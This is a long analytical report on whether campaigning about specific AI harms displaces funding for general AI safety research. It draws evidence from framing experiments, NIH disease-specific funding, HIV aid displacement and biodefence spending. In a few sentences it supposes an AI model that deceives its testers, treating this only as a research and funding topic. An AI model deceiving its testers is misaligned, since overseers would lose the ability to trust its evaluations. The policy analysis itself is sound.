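None of these experiments compared one AI problem with another. Researchers have made that comparison mainly in studies of the public, mainly to test the criticism that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its possible benefits. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results later.

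The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe made participants in the United States and the United Kingdom more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Even those who read these headlines remained much more concerned about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses, than about the end of humanity.

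A finding of no effect is convincing only if the sample was large enough to detect one. With 1,000 people reading each of two sets of headlines, researchers will usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Hoes and Gilardi had 10,800 participants, so they are unlikely to have missed a large distraction effect, though they could have missed a slight one.

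The claim about product regulation is that specific harms are the distraction. Hoes and Gilardi's result concerns distraction in the opposite direction, so a person could accept all of their findings and still believe that claim.

The same result may not hold in reverse. People already cared a great deal about bias and jobs, so a headline about extinction would have had to change firm opinions. Support for research on controlling advanced models is probably much easier to shift, because most people have never thought about it. Survey respondents can also say they are very worried about every risk, while legislators often have to choose among them.

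*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, makes a similar distinction. It takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but treats the effects on institutions' agendas and funding as open questions. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

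One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read about immediate harms. Comparing that group's fear of catastrophe with the other participants' would come closer to testing the claim about product regulation. Even then, fear of catastrophe is a poor measure of support for research, since someone terrified of AI might prefer a ban.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people read about one specific harm and then decide how much the government should spend on general-purpose safety research. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing some participants a story about a chatbot and a suicide, and others a story about a model that deceived its testers. They could then ask everyone to divide $100 million among chatbot enforcement, general safety research, and unrelated uses such as schools, roads or a tax cut. The unrelated uses are necessary because, if participants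 could choose only between the two kinds of AI spending, every extra dollar for one would come from the other, and researchers would find displacement whatever participants believed.

### Search traffic and grants in 2023

Public concern about extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and a series of public warnings. An informal analysis posted online around the end of that year used this rise to check the claim that attention to extinction risk distracts from AI's present harms. Its author works on AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

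Google searches for most of the present-harm topics in the analysis, such as algorithmic bias and copyright, grew over the period. The author used a statistical model to estimate how interest in extinction affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. For most other topics, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. The author called the evidence weak, and the model leaves out many factors that could affect several topics at once, such as a lawsuit in the news.

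In 2021 the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, after that spring's alarm about AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on current harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

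Nobody knows what these groups would have received if the public had never heard about extinction risk, and foundations may have decided on some of the grants before the spring. Still, given the figures, an immediate collapse in funding for work on present harms is very unlikely. The figures concern private donors, who can raise their total spending on AI much more easily than a government department with a fixed budget.

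Competition between AI problems seems most likely where an agenda has a fixed number of places. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, could be made longer to fit more subjects, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs despite the new interest in extinction. The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November lasted two days and had room for only a few sessions. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other processes were better suited to present harms.

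### Which messages move the public

Campaigners have started to test their messages. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes one such test, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia a short text on one AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each text came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the size of the problem. Both versions raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

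Chemical weapons were among the topics, so a writer can illustrate even a rare and extreme danger with a person's story. General-purpose research has no obvious victim, but an advocate for it could do something similar with the Raine case. No published experiment seems to have tested whether readers of such a story would then want a research programme or only want to punish the company.

Stories were clearly more effective than statistics in Ward's experiment on the public, while Schiff and Schiff found the two about equally effective with legislators. This may be because Ward measured reported concern and Schiff and Schiff measured clicks on a link, or because legislative offices want facts they can use in a speech. A message that does well with the public may therefore do no better than a fact sheet with the legislators who write budgets.

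In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a British trial that measured willingness to act. It had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, then scored each harm on how strongly it moved them. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

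The low score for harm to relationships is a little surprising, given how much attention legislators pay to companion chatbots. But the trial did not separately test messages about children and chatbots, and those might have scored much higher.

The choice of petition may matter more than the ranking of the messages. The petition asked for regulation, so the trial shows which messages recruit people to a campaign for rules. Persuading voters to support a research budget could require a different message. If campaign groups keep choosing messages by how many signatures they win for regulation, they will gradually get better at arguing for regulation than for research, even if they want both. The product-regulation frame could then crowd out research without any legislator preferring it.

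An earlier online experiment compared newspaper-style articles written to arouse fear or hope about AI. The fearful article did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt more hopeful supported the pause less. This experiment also measured support for restricting companies. None of the tests described here measured what level of public spending on safety research people would choose.

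A frame that fails with the public can also succeed with politicians. A three-person team from the campaign group ControlAI warned members of the British Parliament that AI could cause human extinction, and more than 100 members from several parties publicly backed AI safety measures. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have done so after hearing a different argument. But a personal meeting, unlike a headline, gives a campaigner time to explain an unfamiliar danger.

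### Time, competing messages and money

Most of these effects may be short-lived. Ward's participants reported their concern before and after reading a single text, and the think tank's webinar took place within weeks of its emails. An effect on beliefs has to last until the next budget decision to influence it, and that may be a year or more away. Hjort and colleagues did find effects on mayors' beliefs more than a year later, but those mayors could adopt a cheap policy as soon as they got home.

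Hearing a message repeatedly for years may not have the same effect as reading it once. Surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, suggest that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% over two years in which campaigners talked about the danger more. Other events will have influenced those answers, and without a control group nobody can separate their effect from that of the campaigns. But the drop does show that a jump in concern during a single online session is little evidence of what people will think two years later.

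Experimenters also tend to test messages that face little competition. In Zelizer's state, no registered lobbyist represented veterans and the veterans' committee no longer existed, so one staff member with a one-page report could make a large difference. In Washington, by contrast, about 3,570 federal lobbyists now work on AI policy, by one count, and an office may hear about an injured child and about competition with China on the same day.

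Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) describes four quick randomised trials of fact sheets sent to state legislators and to state and federal staff. The topics included COVID-19 and police violence, on which offices were already hearing from many other people. The researchers found support for some ways of getting the offices' attention under these conditions. However, they did not test the fact sheets against replies from an opponent, which a company facing a new liability law would certainly send.

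It would be hard to find enough participants for an experiment on real budget decisions. Suppose a researcher wanted to test whether a briefing in the research frame leads congressional offices to request report language on AI safety research. Such requests are rare. If, for example, 2% of offices would make one anyway and the briefing doubled that to 4%, the researcher would need about 1,140 offices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Congress has only 535 voting members. State legislatures have more than enough members, but they control very little of the public money for AI safety research.

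## Disease-by-disease funding of medical research in the United States

For decades, American patients' groups have asked Congress to fund research on specific diseases. Most of this money goes to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which keeps detailed records of who receives it. Researchers have used those records to study whether naming a harm increases funding for research on it, whether other research loses funding as a result, and whether money for one disease also produces knowledge that helps with others.

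### How Congress came to fund research by disease

The federal government first funded medical research on a large scale during the Second World War, mostly through contracts, which let officials set the goals of the work. After the war, NIH relied on grants, which let scientists choose the problem and propose how to study it. *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?*, a blog post by former NIH official Ginexi, draws this contrast and puts NIH's 1962 budget at 1,000 times its 1938 level.

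Congress divided most of the growing NIH budget by disease. It had created the National Cancer Institute in 1937, and after the Second World War it added institutes for heart disease, mental illness and other conditions, often because advocates asked for them. NIH now has 27 institutes and centres. Most cover a disease or a part of the body and receive their own appropriation. A few do not fit this pattern, such as the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds research on basic biological processes.

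NIH organizes scientific review largely by field rather than by disease. A biologist who wants to study how cancer cells send signals applies to the cancer institute, but a committee of cell-signalling specialists judges the proposal, along with signalling proposals about diabetes or heart disease. For most of NIH's history, each institute funded the proposals assigned to it roughly in rank order until its money ran out. Scientists therefore decided most of what counted as good cancer research, within the cancer budget that Congress set.

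Congress can also ask for research on a particular topic through report language. Researchers who study NIH call these requests *soft earmarks*, because they name a topic without legally reserving money for it. NIH often responds with a *request for applications*, a call for proposals on a set topic with its own budget, usually $2 million to $3 million.

### The National Cancer Act of 1971

The best-known campaign for research on a single disease began in the late 1960s. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, and her allies took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. In 1971 the advice columnist Ann Landers asked her readers to write to their senators, and they sent hundreds of thousands of letters.

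The campaigners wanted a separate cancer agency modelled on the space programme. Many scientists objected that nobody knew enough biology to plan a cure the way engineers had planned a moon landing, and that a separate agency would cut cancer research off from the fields it depended on. Congress compromised with the National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed that December. The act kept the cancer institute inside NIH but let it send its budget request straight to the president, who would also appoint its director.

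The National Cancer Act of 1971 authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, and Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion. Between 1971 and 1975, the National Cancer Institute's annual budget roughly tripled, from about $230 million to about $690 million. The budget for the rest of NIH grew by 43%, from about $980 million to $1.4 billion, while consumer prices rose by about a third.

The act clearly helped cancer research, but a single episode is not enough to show how it affected funding for the rest of NIH. If the rest of NIH would have grown by 43% without the campaign, it lost nothing, but if it would have grown by 60%, it was about $170 million a year worse off by 1975, more than a third of the increase for cancer.

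### Whether naming a disease raises its funding

Many other groups followed the cancer campaigners. Best's *Illnesses as Interests* describes how people with serious diseases founded hundreds of nonprofits over three decades, held fundraising walks and lobbied Congress for research on their own conditions. That growth let researchers compare diseases with strong advocates to diseases with weak ones.

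In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, Best (2012) used data on 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007 to look for a relationship between the strength of advocacy for a disease and its federal research funding. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received more, according to the University of Michigan's *Disease advocacy has changed how medical research is funded*.

*Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Hegde and Sampat, 2015) examined how lobbying influences the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is supposed to choose projects on scientific merit. The study used data from 1998 to 2008 on 955 rare diseases, including cystic fibrosis and Huntington's disease. NIH did not publish a spending figure for most of these diseases, so Hegde and Sampat estimated funding by searching grant records for keywords. They compared their estimates with NIH's own figures for 33 of the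 diseases.

They found that diseases whose advocates lobbied were more likely to receive soft earmarks, and that grants followed the earmarks. Lobbying helped raise new funding for rare-disease programmes by 3% to 15% a year, according to a Nature article excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014). For a disease with $2 million in new grants, that would be an extra $60,000 to $300,000.

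NIH staff confirmed this influence to the economist Kyle Myers and told him that congressional staff often followed up a written request with phone calls and visits.

Neither study randomly assigned advocacy to diseases. Patients may organise when a disease is spreading or when a new discovery makes a treatment look possible, and NIH might have spent more in either case. Hegde and Sampat's results suggest this happens, since groups lobbied more for diseases with a heavier burden and better scientific opportunities. Some of the 3% to 15% may therefore be money that scientists would have won anyway. Still, the two studies found effects in the same direction using different diseases and measures, and NIH staff confirmed the mechanism, so naming a disease to Congress probably does bring it money.

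### How advocates changed the standard of fairness

Best's more original claim is that disease advocates changed how policymakers judged the whole budget. Legislators had tended to see research funding as support for scientists, so a fair system would fund the best proposals. According to The Society Pages' summary of her article, advocates persuaded them to see patients as the beneficiaries. Under that view, a fair system gives each group of patients its due.

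Legislators who think this way need to compare patients with different diseases, and advocates promoted measures for doing so. A common one is research dollars per death. Suppose one disease kills 40,000 people a year and receives $600 million, or $15,000 per death, while another kills 150,000 and receives $150 million, or $1,000 per death. Advocates for patients with the second disease can present that gap to a committee as an injustice, even if the scientists studying that disease have submitted few good proposals.

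Best also found that judgements about who deserves help became more important in policymaking. This can hurt patients whom the public blames for their illness, such as smokers with lung cancer, however strong the scientific case for studying their disease.

Allocating money by number of victims works poorly for general research. Basic biology, such as the study of cell division, has no figure for dollars per death because it isn't tied to a single cause of death. General-purpose AI safety research would have the same problem if legislators divided AI money by the number of people each harm had injured. Research on chatbots and self-harm would have a claim to funding, but research on whether future models might deceive their testers would have none until such a model had done serious damage.

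Basic biology has nevertheless kept its own institute and a large budget. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences received more than $3 billion in 2024, a little under half of what the cancer institute received. Disease institutes also fund a great deal of basic research.

### Whether other research loses

The Los Angeles Times' *Medical research funding tied to advocacy, study finds* (2012) presents the NIH budget as zero-sum, with diseases that have strong advocates gaining money at the expense of others. This is roughly true within any one year, because once Congress has set an institute's budget, a soft earmark for one disease leaves less for the institute's other work.

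Whether a disease loses out is less clear over a longer period, because the total budget changes. Congress doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, in the middle of the years Best studied. A disease's share could have shrunk then even as its funding grew. The answer depends on how much Congress would have given NIH if patients had never organised, which neither Best nor Hegde and Sampat estimate.

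Best's data cover 53 diseases, so she could observe funding losses only among diseases, not in basic science. Her results are good evidence that well-organised advocates for one harm can win money at the expense of a harm whose advocates are badly organised, but much weaker evidence for the claim at issue for AI, that harm-specific funding reduces funding for general research.

Public grants could also lead companies to abandon their own research projects. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) found that more NIH money in an area led to more private patents there, with no sign that companies invested less in other areas to compensate. This is reassuring about private research, but it does not show how Congress divides public money.

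### Whether money for one disease helps with others

The same study provides the best estimate of spillovers. Azoulay and colleagues started with 153,076 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2005 and identified the scientific articles that acknowledged each one. They then searched about 316,000 life-science patents granted up to 2012 for citations to those articles. They could therefore trace money from an institute to a company's invention, even if it came many years later and treated a different disease.

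NIH may put money into fields that are about to produce inventions anyway, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas would mislead. The economists instead used differences in funding that came from NIH's ranking rules and had nothing to do with scientific promise.

Two cancer proposals can receive the same raw score from different committees but different ranks. One may rank near the top because its committee also reviewed weak diabetes proposals that year, while the other ranks lower because its committee reviewed strong ones. The cancer institute funds by rank, so it may fund the first proposal and reject the second, although reviewers thought them equally good.

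The economists looked at the 25 proposals on either side of each institute's cut-off, where such accidents mattered most. If an area of research had six proposals in that window, they expected three to succeed. If five succeeded, the area had received two unexpected grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average of $1.6 million each. They called this *windfall* funding and measured how many more patents followed in areas that received it.

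An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents, or roughly one for every two to three grants. When they divided the patents by disease, they estimated that the same $10 million produced 1.4 patents for the disease whose institute had paid and 2.2 for other diseases. (These add up to more than 2.7, so they are better for comparing the two groups than for counting patents.)

The difference between 1.4 and 2.2 is well within the margin of error. A simpler statistical method, which used all differences in funding instead of only the windfalls, gave 2.7 patents for the same disease and 2.3 for others. The safest conclusion is that about half of the measured benefit went to diseases other than the one Congress had funded.

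Azoulay and colleagues (2015), in an earlier version of the paper, note that much of the research behind the HIV drugs of the 1990s came from grants that the cancer institute had made in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists then suspected that viruses caused many cancers, so they used cancer funding to study viruses. No advocate could have asked Congress to prepare for HIV, because nobody had heard of it.

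However, the study covers only proposals that scientists devised themselves and submitted to a standing committee. It excludes requests for applications, which special committees judged. The result therefore shows that a disease label on an institute's budget does little to confine the knowledge it produces to that disease, as long as scientists choose the projects. A narrow programme with topics fixed in advance might produce much less for other diseases.

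Patents are also an imperfect measure, because a company may cite an article for legal reasons without having learned from it, and a discovery that changes how doctors treat patients may never lead to a patent. Azoulay and colleagues did not compare disease money with the same amount given to basic biology, so they cannot say whether $10 million for general research would have done even more for the other diseases.

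### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

If scientists readily follow money, a large programme on one harm could leave neighbouring fields with few researchers. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how readily they follow it by studying which scientists answered NIH's requests for applications. An algorithm scored how similar each request's text was to a scientist's earlier articles, giving more weight to rare shared terms. Myers used these scores to estimate how much extra money it took to draw scientists to topics further from their usual work.

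He found that scientists were very reluctant to change topics. A change of one standard deviation in similarity, which is quite small, affected their decision as much as a fourfold change in grant money. In his example, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could move on to very similar work, testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. NIH would have to offer about four times as much money to make the virologist equally willing to work on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

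The abstract of a draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year, which implies a starting grant of around $330,000 a year. Some of the cost is practical, since a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, and some comes from the years a scientist has spent learning one subject.

This finding weakens one version of the diversion argument. A programme on chatbots and children would probably not pull many researchers away from distant work on controlling advanced models unless it paid them extremely well. It would mostly attract people whose work was already close to the topic. But those people include researchers who study how to make models follow their rules, and the managers of a general programme would most want to keep them.

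The same reluctance makes targeted programmes expensive. Myers also estimated how productive the resulting grants were and concluded that the extra cost may be more than offset, because targeted calls attracted more productive scientists. The earlier draft put the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about the same level. Neither version supports the view that targeted money is mostly wasted.

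Redirecting researchers may cost less in AI, where many are young and need computing power more than specialised laboratories. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) stresses that scientists are costly to redirect once their careers have begun. A government that wants more general safety research might therefore get more for its money by funding doctoral students than by trying to attract established scientists from other subjects.

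### Whether targeting distorts priorities

Critics of disease lobbying argue that it directs research money to the diseases whose patients organise best. Breast cancer has millions of survivors who can march and write letters, while people with a disease that kills within months have little time to do either. A legislature that responds to advocates will tend to neglect people with such rapidly fatal diseases, and neglect people who have not yet fallen ill even more. The future victims of an AI failure are in a similar position to people who have not yet fallen ill.

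Critics also think disease categories fit biology badly. Azoulay and colleagues write that disease institutes, "though useful for mobilizing funding", may not reflect how much progress depends on ideas from different fields. NIH directors have made similar arguments since the agency's early years, especially when advocates wanted their own institute.

Defenders of disease-by-disease funding reply that Congress would never have spent so much on biology if it had been asked to fund basic research directly. A voter whose mother has cancer can see the point of a cancer institute, and the institute can then fund research on cell division in frog embryos. If this is right, basic science gets a smaller share of a much larger budget and ends up with more money.

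NIH officials also soften Congress's demands. After the Zika outbreak, Congress used report language to ask for research on the virus. NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request for applications, but Myers notes that the request also covered many drug-resistant bacteria and other emerging viruses. Staff told him they used such requests to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which tend to be in subjects that scientists neglect when they choose their own topics.

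The critics are right that advocacy changes which diseases receive money. The defenders have the better case on basic science, though it isn't proven. NIH grew very large while Congress was funding it by disease, and about half of the measurable benefit went to diseases other than the one being funded. But Congress was also responding to the prestige of science after the war, to universities in nearly every state and, in the late 1990s, to a budget surplus. Nobody has separated the effect of patients' groups from these other influences.

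### When the comparison applies to AI safety

The history of disease-by-disease medical funding is encouraging for people who want to win funding for AI safety by focusing on specific harms, but its results depended on conditions that AI may not meet.

When Congress gave the National Cancer Institute more money in 1971, the institute was 34 years old and had staff, review committees and many scientists seeking grants, so it could turn the money into research within a year or two. A legislature that wanted to spend a similar sum on AI safety would have to expand small testing bodies or work through a general science funder. If it gave the money to a consumer-protection agency with a mandate to police chatbots, the agency could spend it all on lawyers and investigators rather than research.

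NIH also has to be willing and able to spend the money. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports Ginexi's count that 205 of the 336 NIH forecasts still listed as open had passed their promised date without a full announcement. NIH publishes these forecasts to tell scientists what research it plans to fund. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, Ginexi argued that the law behind NIH's grants rests on the principle that scientists should make scientific judgements without political direction. If officials can stall or redirect grants, naming a research topic guarantees much less than it did in the years these studies cover.

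Patients' groups and the families who campaign about chatbots ask for different things. Somebody with Huntington's disease has no company to sue and no product to ban, so research is the obvious remedy. The parents of a child who died after talking to a chatbot can sue, or demand a law or an age limit, and may see research as an excuse for delay. NIH's history therefore shows what happens when advocates name a harm and ask for science, but not what happens when they ask for rules, as the product-regulation frame encourages them to do. An advocate could ask for a research programme alongside a chatbot law, but would need the families' support.

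Spillovers depend on how the funder defines the work. A grant to find out why safeguards fail in long conversations would let a scientist study how models represent rules and why they stop following them, much as virologists used cancer funding to study viruses. A contract to build a filter for messages about self-harm would not allow that kind of research. The evidence of spillovers at NIH comes only from grants whose topics scientists chose, so a legislature that wants general knowledge from a programme aimed at a specific harm would be safer letting researchers choose the projects.

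Spillovers in medicine were also slow. Only about a fifth of the NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 1985 produced research that a patent cited within ten years, and some three decades passed before the cancer institute's work on viruses became useful against HIV. AI research has shorter cycles because researchers can test an idea on a model in weeks, but the models also change quickly. A finding about chatbots that took ten years to reach the rest of the field would probably arrive too late to help with the systems people worry about now.

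## Whether money for HIV and biodefence reduced other health spending

In the early 2000s, rich countries sharply increased their aid for HIV in poorer ones, and the US government began a large programme of research on biological weapons after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. Spending on both rose suddenly, so researchers could look for losses in related work more easily than during the slow growth of America's disease institutes.

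### Disease-specific and general health programmes

Health specialists call a programme against one disease *vertical*. A vertical HIV programme might run its own clinics, buy its own drugs and hire its own nurses. A *horizontal* programme trains nurses, repairs clinics and equips laboratories for patients with any illness. Donors can also take a *diagonal* approach, pursuing results against one disease while fixing general weaknesses that hinder this work, such as unreliable drug supplies (Allan, 2010, *Is the backlash against AIDS-specific funding justified?*).

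Horizontal programmes, like general-purpose safety research, have no obvious group of victims to campaign for them. But health systems mostly deliver treatments that already exist, so the HIV case is better evidence of how budgets and workers respond to a named threat than of how knowledge spreads.

Global funding for AIDS rose from $292 million in 1996 to $8.9 billion in 2006 and $13.7 billion in 2009, according to figures Allan cites. Much of the growth came through the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which began in 2002, and the American programme PEPFAR, which began in 2003. *‘Show me the money’*, an analysis of American health aid from 1995 to 2019, reports that HIV funding in Uganda and Ethiopia exceeded the government's whole health budget in 2003 and 2004. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV, which about 3% of its people had, and $18 million for malaria, its leading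 cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources".

Roger England made the best-known case against HIV spending in the *British Medical Journal*. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* summarises his view that HIV received far more aid than its share of the world's disease justified, and that HIV programmes had undermined health systems. These complaints are separate, since Rwanda's donors may have divided their money badly even if malaria would have received no more than $18 million without the HIV campaign.

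### Shares and sums in health aid

Jeremy Shiffman examined what donors had promised to spend in *Has donor prioritization of HIV/AIDS displaced aid for other health issues?* (2008). HIV's share of health aid rose from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05. Total health aid also quadrupled, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion in 2004 dollars, as the Center for Global Development pointed out in a commentary on the paper. On those figures, aid for everything except HIV roughly tripled, from $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion, even though its share of the total fell from about 95% to about 70%.

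Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, though far more slowly than aid for HIV. The exception was population and reproductive health, which includes family planning. It received $890 million in 1992 and $887 million in 2005, according to *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs*, a paper sympathetic to HIV funding. Of the areas in Shiffman's data, this one is the most likely to have lost money to HIV, but there are other possible causes. From 2001 the Bush administration refused family planning aid to foreign groups that provided or promoted abortion, and donors had for years been losing interest in slowing population growth.

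In 2009 Shiffman returned to the question with David Berlan and Tamara Hafner in *Has aid for AIDS raised all health funding boats?* Allan reports their figures, which show that HIV's share of health aid rose from 5.5% to almost half between 1998 and 2007, while the share for strengthening health systems fell from 62.3% to 23.9%. Total health aid had to grow about 2.6 times for health systems to receive the same amount in 2007 as in 1998. The three researchers concluded that aid for HIV may have caused aid for health systems and population to stagnate, but may have helped some other causes.

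Allan objects that each grant was assigned to one category according to its main purpose. If an HIV grant also paid to train general nurses, the whole grant counted as HIV spending. This could matter a good deal, since *Investment in HIV/AIDS programs* estimates that PEPFAR alone spent nearly $640 million on health systems in 2007. HIV's share of the world's health aid that year is also uncertain. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non- HIV priority services in Zambia* gives it as either 23% or 47%, depending on the data source.

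Lieberman, Gottret and colleagues (2009), in *International Health Financing and the Response to AIDS*, also found large absolute increases for other health causes, and credited the HIV response with drawing new attention to health in general. However, they found few rigorous studies of whether HIV money had changed other funding. Other causes might have gained even more without the HIV campaign, so the increases alone don't show what effect it had.

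### Comparing countries

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to estimate what other causes would have received. They reported that HIV aid displaced aid for malaria and for the health sector in general, but not for tuberculosis. According to an earlier working paper, they used records of what donors had actually paid to 44 countries between 1991 and 2007, all with significant HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. For each country, they tested whether aid for another cause tended to fall when HIV aid rose, in the same year or the next. They controlled for the country's income, its lasting differences from other countries, and anything that affected all countries in a given year.

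When HIV aid to a country rose by 1%, its health-sector aid fell by about 0.09% that year. If the two kinds of aid were the same size, each extra dollar for HIV would have displaced about nine cents of health-sector aid. The study found no effect on tuberculosis aid, perhaps because HIV makes tuberculosis much more likely to develop and donors treat the two diseases together. It also did not find that HIV money for one country reduced health aid to other countries.

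The malaria estimate is too large to believe. The study found that a 1% rise in HIV aid led to an 11% fall in malaria aid the following year. At that rate, doubling a country's HIV aid would remove more than 99.9% of its malaria aid, but HIV aid rose many times over in this period without such a collapse. The result may be a sign that malaria lost some money, but the figure is useless. All of the displacement disappeared when the study looked only at countries where no more than 1% of people aged 15 to 49 had HIV.

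These findings seem to conflict with the rising totals in Shiffman's data, but both could be right. If AIDS campaigners made donors more generous towards malaria everywhere, Lordan and colleagues would miss that gain, because their method removes changes that all countries share. They would find only that malaria aid grew less in countries that received the most new HIV money. A health minister in one of those countries could rightly complain of displacement even if malaria programmes worldwide were better funded than before.

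### Governments and health workers

Records of aid also don't show how governments in poor countries respond to it. A government might spend $100 million of its own money on health and receive another $50 million from donors for HIV. If it then moves $20 million from its clinics to roads, other health care loses $20 million even though no donor has cut aid. Julio Frenk, a former Mexican health minister quoted by Harvard Medical School, says this does harm because donors reserve their money for diseases such as AIDS, so the government cannot use it to fill the gap in its general budget.

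Governments don't always respond this way. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* cites research suggesting that Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand spent more of their own money on HIV when donors spent more. It suggests that governments may be more likely to withdraw their own money when aid is untargeted or pays for something they already funded, and less likely when aid extends an existing programme. If so, money for a specific harm can be less likely to displace government spending than general money, because a finance ministry can't as easily treat it as a replacement for its own.

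Grépin (2012) studied sub-Saharan Africa in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed...* and found that between 2003 and 2010 HIV aid had crowded out childhood immunisation in some countries in the region, especially those with the fewest health workers per person. The aid may also have improved some services for mothers, such as prenatal blood tests. Both results are consistent with a shortage of staff, since a donor can double its spending in a year but a country needs years to train a nurse. A nurse who tests pregnant women for HIV can easily run other blood tests, but cannot vaccinate children in another village at the same time.

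Other studies found little harm. Medical Xpress (2012) reported on a study of Rwandan clinics, which found that HIV programmes did not reduce other services. It also described a study of Ethiopia, where HIV money may have drawn health workers from public clinics into charities, but immunisation rates still rose and death rates fell. *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (2012) reports that the American programme was associated with more births in clinics among women without HIV, perhaps because they could use the same buildings and staff.

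The effects of HIV funding on other health services are hard to separate from the effects of the epidemic. Botswana lost 17% of its health workforce to AIDS between 1999 and 2005, a figure that Allan cites to show that treating HIV also preserves the staff on whom other patients depend. Case and Paxson (2009), in *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, examined 14 countries and found that care for mothers and children deteriorated in most respects for births between 1988 and 2005. Much of that decline came before the largest aid programmes. Donors then sent money to the places where the epidemic was worst, so an analyst could mistake damage from the disease for an effect of the money.

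AI safety has a similar shortage of trained people, so a new programme on one harm could draw scientists away from general research for several years, even if it took none of that research's funding.

### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

American spending on civilian biodefence rose from $414 million in 2001 to an estimated $7.6 billion in 2005. Part of it went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that funds most research on infections. Its biodefence budget grew from $42 million to $1.66 billion over the same years.

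In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists protested to the director of NIH in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues), published in *Science*. They complained that NIAID had chosen to favour research of "high biodefense, but low public health significance" (quoted in The Daily Princetonian, 2005). They had counted grants that passed through four of the committees that review proposals, comparing 1996–2000 with the period from 2001 to January 2005. The last column of the table adjusts for the second period being eight months shorter.

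| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in grants per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely biological weapons, such as anthrax | 33 | 497 | up about 17-fold |
| Model microbes, which scientists use to study basic biology | 490 | 289 | down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 16% |

The signatories published the uncorrected falls of 41% and 27%. Even after the correction, general microbiology lost roughly one grant for every two that biodefence gained, if the counts are right and nothing else caused the change. The signatories also said that scientists and institutions were leaving general microbiology for biodefence.

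Two weeks later, NIAID officials objected in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that the four committees handled only some of the relevant proposals. The number of committees reviewing proposals on how bacteria work had grown from 21 to 30 between 2000 and 2004, so a grant missing from the signatories' count might have gone through a different committee. The signatories had also searched a public database for words in grant summaries, which can mislead. For example, more summaries mentioned plague than there were grants to study the plague bacterium.

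By NIAID's own figures, its spending on everything except biodefence rose from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005, or 52%. Non-biodefence spending across NIH rose by 50%. That is a rough guide to what would have happened without the anthrax letters, and by that standard NIAID's other work did not lose funding. NIAID also said that the government had already decided to give the new biodefence money to NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security. If so, microbiologists could never have had it for general research. NIAID had an interest in saying this, but it is very plausible because Congress was responding to an attack.

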